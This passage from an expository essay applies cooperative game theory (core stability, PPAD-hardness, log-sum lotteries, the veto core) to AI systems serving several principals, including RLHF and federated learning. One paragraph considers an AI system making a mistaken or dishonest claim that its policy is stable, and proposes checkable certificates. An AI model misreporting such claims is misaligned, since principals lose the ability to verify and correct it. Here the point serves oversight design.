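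Somebody has to supply V(S) before the computation starts. A hundred principals form more than 10^30 coalitions. Even counting only groups of up to three, there are 166,750, and each group would have to estimate the value of a system that nobody has built. The group's members would have a reason to exaggerate, because a better outside option entitles them to more from the shared system. The AI system could make the estimates itself, but then it would be deciding which groups have the power to object. Basing V(S) on shares of the existing system takes much less information, since 5,000 payoffs describe the whole game for a hundred principals and 50 policies.

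### From theorems about games to AI systems

No published work seems to apply PPAD-hardness directly to AI alignment. The nearest result in machine learning is the hardness proof in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*. In alignment research, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) analyses how long several agents need to agree on several objectives. That time can grow with the number of possible tasks even if the agents have unlimited computing power, so this barrier is separate from PPAD-hardness. The conclusions here about AI principals therefore combine theorems about games with inferences.

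Unless PPAD is in FP, no algorithm finds a stable point of every balanced game in polynomial time. An AI system running on an ordinary computer is an algorithm, so greater capability does not remove this worst-case barrier. It may still help with typical games, where a capable system might recognise an easy structure, guess a stable point and check it, or discover a better rule, as GPT-6 Astra did for committee elections. Such a system might even find a polynomial-time algorithm for all of PPAD. The barrier also matters little when there are few principals. If five principals each have 0 and ten other possible payoffs, there are only 161,051 candidate vectors to check.

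An operator might consider only small groups, because large ones find it hard to organise. This reduces the number of questions to ask, but finding a stable point is provably PPAD-hard even when no group has more than three members. No study seems to have tested whether real principals' preferences contain the overlapping loops that make these games hard. Ignoring large groups also weakens the guarantee, because one of them may still organise.

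Many games have several stable points, so stability alone is not enough to choose an outcome. If two agents are dividing a pie and each gets nothing without an agreement, every division of the whole pie is stable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which the first agent's payoff is its share and the second's is the square root of its share. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the payoffs, gives the first agent about 0.667 of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum possible payoffs, gives the first agent about 0.618.

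An AI system that returns the first stable point it finds makes such a choice without stating it. In an earlier example, the starting column of Scarf's algorithm decided whether player 1 got 2 or 0. We can infer that choosing a search method is partly a decision about whose interests to favour, so the principals have reason to want a say in it. But they cannot simply ask for the stable point that best serves some agreed goal, because finding it may be much harder than finding an arbitrary one, as in the Chicago bus study.

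Principals also need a way to check a claim that a policy is stable. This is easy if they have a list of what each coalition can do, but it is coNP-complete for some games with short descriptions. An AI system could therefore be right that its policy is stable and still have no short proof. The principals could not then tell a correct claim from a mistaken or dishonest one. They could protect themselves by accepting only policies that come with a certificate. Systems of payments are one kind, and *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* gives another for committees, which is a set of weights on the candidates. If the committee and its weights pass a polynomial-time test, the committee is stable.

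### A lottery over policies

Finding a stable point becomes easy if groups have a claim on the shared system's behaviour and no outside options. Suppose the system draws its policy from a lottery whose probabilities everyone can inspect. We set each principal's payoff to 0 for the outcome where the system does nothing. A group S of the n principals is entitled to |S|/n of the probability. It blocks a lottery if it can distribute its share among the policies so that every member expects more from that share alone, with a payoff of 0 for the remaining probability, than from the whole lottery. Probability is then a common budget, so the log-sum rule gives a stable lottery.

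For example, three research departments share an AI assistant that can follow any of four policies:

| Policy | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Joint project | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Serve 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the joint project has probability x and Serve 3 has probability 1 − x, the expected payoffs are 6x, 6x and 10(1 − x). The sum of their logarithms is greatest at x = 2/3, where the payoffs are 4, 4 and 3.33.

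The same rates that certify a log-sum spending plan show that this lottery is stable. They are 10/4 = 2.5 for Serve 1 and for Serve 2, 6/4 + 6/4 = 3 for the joint project, and 10/3.33 = 3 for Serve 3. The limit is 3 instead of 1 because the budget is one unit of probability, not one dollar per person.

Maximising the total payoff fails here, as it did with the park and the library, because it would always choose the joint project and leave principal 3 with nothing. Giving each principal's favourite policy a third of the probability is not stable either. Everyone would get 3.33, but principals 1 and 2 could put their combined two-thirds on the joint project and get 4 each.

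The log-sum lottery is not the only stable one. The operator could move up to 1/9 of the probability from the joint project to Serve 1, and no group could block the resulting lottery. This would raise principal 1's payoff to as much as 4.44 and lower principal 2's to as little as 3.33. The operator could favour principal 2 in the same way.

The outcome also depends on the zero point. Suppose the operator wrongly adds 5 to principal 3's payoff from every policy, perhaps by including benefits that principal 3 would get without the system. Serve 3 now seems worth 15 to principal 3, and the other policies 5. The log-sum rule then always chooses the joint project, because it seems to give principal 3 a third of the best possible payoff. Serve 3's probability falls from 1/3 to 0, even though principal 3's ranking of the policies has not changed.

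Principals can also gain by lying, as Bob did with the park and the library. If principal 1 claims the joint project is worth only 4.5, principal 1's true payoff rises from 4 to 4.24, and principal 2's falls to 3.64. The new lottery is still stable at the true payoffs, so a test for stability would not expose the lie.

Proportional entitlement requires someone to decide who counts as a principal. If principal 3 registers twice, the rule applies to four principals and gives Serve 3 half the probability. Principal 3 then gets 5, and the other two get 3 each.

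The guarantee applies before the draw. If the system draws once for an irreversible decision and the joint project comes up, principal 3 gets nothing and may refuse to accept the result. If it draws separately for each of thousands of small tasks, each principal's average payoff will be close to its expected payoff.

Outside options can make the problem hard again. Suppose principals 1 and 2 could leave, run the joint project on their own system and get 5 each. They would then reject the log-sum lottery, which gives them only 4 each. The shared system can keep them by choosing Serve 1 or Serve 3 with probability one half each, because principal 1 then gets 5 and does not gain by leaving. Replacing Serve 1 with Serve 2 also keeps them. But the average of these two lotteries gives principals 1 and 2 only 2.5 each, so they would leave.

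The stable lotteries therefore no longer form a convex set. With many overlapping groups, the system has to decide which member of each group to satisfy, as in the games of Kintali and colleagues. Their theorem covers arbitrary lists of what groups can do, and nothing in the lottery design prevents outside options from forming one of the hard lists. If the shared system cannot match what balancedness requires, there may be no stable point.

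### Policies that make many decisions

A system that makes a series of decisions has too many policies to list. With 20 situations and three possible actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign an action to every situation. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation and requires only 60 numbers in this example.

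Each principal's expected payoff is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the possible occupancy measures satisfy a short list of linear constraints. We can therefore apply the log-sum rule to 60 variables instead of billions of policies. To check the result, we divide each principal's rewards by that principal's expected payoff, add up the scaled rewards, and solve one ordinary planning problem to find the policy with the highest total. If that total is at most n, no group can block the result.

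Alamdari and colleagues object to such rules because they depend on how we measure payoffs. A system that infers a person's rewards from their behaviour cannot determine their scale or zero point, since changing either leaves the person's best policy the same. Of the two, only the zero point affects what the log-sum rule chooses.

One of their alternatives is the proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced in 1981. It needs only rankings. Roughly, 60% of the principals can veto a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of the possible policies to it. Alamdari and colleagues measure these percentages of policies by volume in the space of occupancy measures and allow a small margin. To find a policy that no group can veto, the principals take turns removing the policies they like least, each removing slightly less than 1/n of the total volume. Any policy left at the end qualifies.

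This is fast because a group's power does not depend on what it could achieve by leaving. For the same reason, a group with a good outside option may still leave. Volume is also a questionable measure of influence, since listing the same action twice can change the volume.

### Statements that a group can accept

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies the veto core to statements written by a language model. The size of a set of statements is the probability that the model would produce one of them. Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If the minority is 2% of the voters, it can veto the insult, because its members all prefer the neutral summaries.

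Their algorithm samples statements and asks voters which they like least. For a margin of ε, the numbers of samples and questions grow roughly as 1/ε², and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Neither number grows with the population, so the algorithm avoids the exponentially many questions needed to ask every coalition. The choice of language model still matters, because it determines how many statements a group must prefer before the group can use its veto. In tests on simulated voters, standard voting rules sometimes chose statements that were far from the veto core.

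*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) also applies the lottery design to text, using the log-sum rule to choose a lottery over complete statements. A principal's payoff from a statement is the probability that a language model imitating that principal would write it. Blair and Larson tested the method on an artificial language of 81 statements, built from three choices at each of four steps. No coalition could block the log-sum lottery at any level of disagreement tested, but coalitions could block both a uniform lottery and the statement with the highest total payoff.

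The method's running time is polynomial in the number of statements, but that number grows exponentially with their length. Three choices at each of 50 steps would give about 7 × 10^23 statements. When the group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson drop the requirement that the outcome be in the core and search for a statement that maximises the lowest payoff.

A stable lottery can also leave some principals without a direct say. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that each agent should control 1/n of the probability and use it only for its favourite option. In their example, one child in a car always gets a good back seat, while another alternates between the front and the worst seat. The first child may be just as happy overall but never gets the front.

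In the three-department example, their rule gives each principal's favourite a third of the probability. Principals 1 and 2 would block this lottery to get higher payoffs. They can't block the log-sum lottery, but it never chooses either of their favourites. Whether a lottery is fair therefore depends on whether the principals care more about payoffs or control.

### Training one model together

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets a group S of the n organisations block a model only if its members prefer another model even after their payoffs from that other model are multiplied by |S|/n. The paper's CoreFed algorithm maximises the product of the payoffs, which is equivalent to the log-sum rule. It finds a stable model for linear and logistic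 regression, and an approximately stable one for some neural networks.

Kroer and Peters point out that scaling a group's payoffs gives a much weaker kind of core than giving the group a share of the resources. The choice of zero point for payoffs can weaken it further. Chaudhury and colleagues define an organisation's payoff as a constant minus its model's average error, where the constant must exceed the worst possible error. If errors range from 0 to 10 and the constant is 100, every payoff is between 90 and 100. Two organisations out of three would then have to raise their payoffs by half to block, which is impossible.

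*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2025) justifies core stability in this setting on the grounds that dissatisfied organisations could stop contributing and train their own model. But they would receive the full value of that model, not two-thirds of it, so they may leave even if the current model is stable under the scaled definition.

### Training on human preferences

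Developers often train chatbots by asking people to choose between pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training makes the chatbot favour responses with high predicted rewards. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), an idealised version of this method ranks responses by their Borda score, the average probability that a person prefers the response to another drawn at random.

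If we treat the three departments' policies as responses and count ties as half, the joint project has the highest score, 0.56, and Serve 3 has the lowest, 0.44. Strong training would therefore make the system choose the joint project almost every time, and principal 3 would block.

Nash learning from human feedback omits the reward model. It looks for a lottery that no alternative beats in pairwise comparisons, and linear programming finds one quickly when the list of responses is short. In the example, two principals prefer the joint project and only one prefers Serve 3, so such a lottery never includes Serve 3 and that one principal gets nothing.

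*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that common training methods can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, with as few as three voters. Allowing more complex reward functions does not solve the problem if their complexity has a fixed limit.

Other methods aim for proportional representation. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) seeks policies that reflect groups in proportion to their size. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward models that together reproduce people's disagreements, then trains a separate policy for each. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) selects or reweights the people who give feedback so that they match the population, much as organisers select a citizens' assembly. But proportional representation does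 not guarantee stability, since principals 1 and 2 would still block a policy that gives each department's favourite a third of the probability.

### Should an AI system aggregate preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects aggregate preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, may be unable to compare some values on one scale, and have preferences that change with context. It adds that optimising aggregate preferences is intractable and gives people incentives to misreport their preferences. It proposes instead that each AI system follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people concerned.

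Removing the need for numerical payoffs would not necessarily make the problem easier, because the hard games can be defined with rankings alone. If groups can rank the possible norms and leave to form other agreements, finding an agreement that no group would leave could be just as hard. Narrow roles would help by reducing the number of parties and options in each negotiation.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also treats alignment as negotiation. It argues that the preferences people share shrink so quickly as the number of people grows that an AI system cannot follow "the values of humanity" in any useful detail. But a stable point does not require shared preferences, since a stable lottery exists even though Principal 3 has nothing in common with the other two departments. The paper's distinction between a system's shareholders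 and the wider public raises a more serious problem for core stability. People the operator does not count as principals cannot block anything, so a policy can be stable and still harm them.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further, claiming that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. If fairness means that no group can do better with its proportional share of the probability, the log-sum lottery is a counterexample. A stricter standard, such as one that also requires equal control, may be impossible to meet. An organiser could give different stakeholders separate systems, but each group would then compare its system with those it could build with new partners, and the organiser would again need to find a stable point of a game with outside options.
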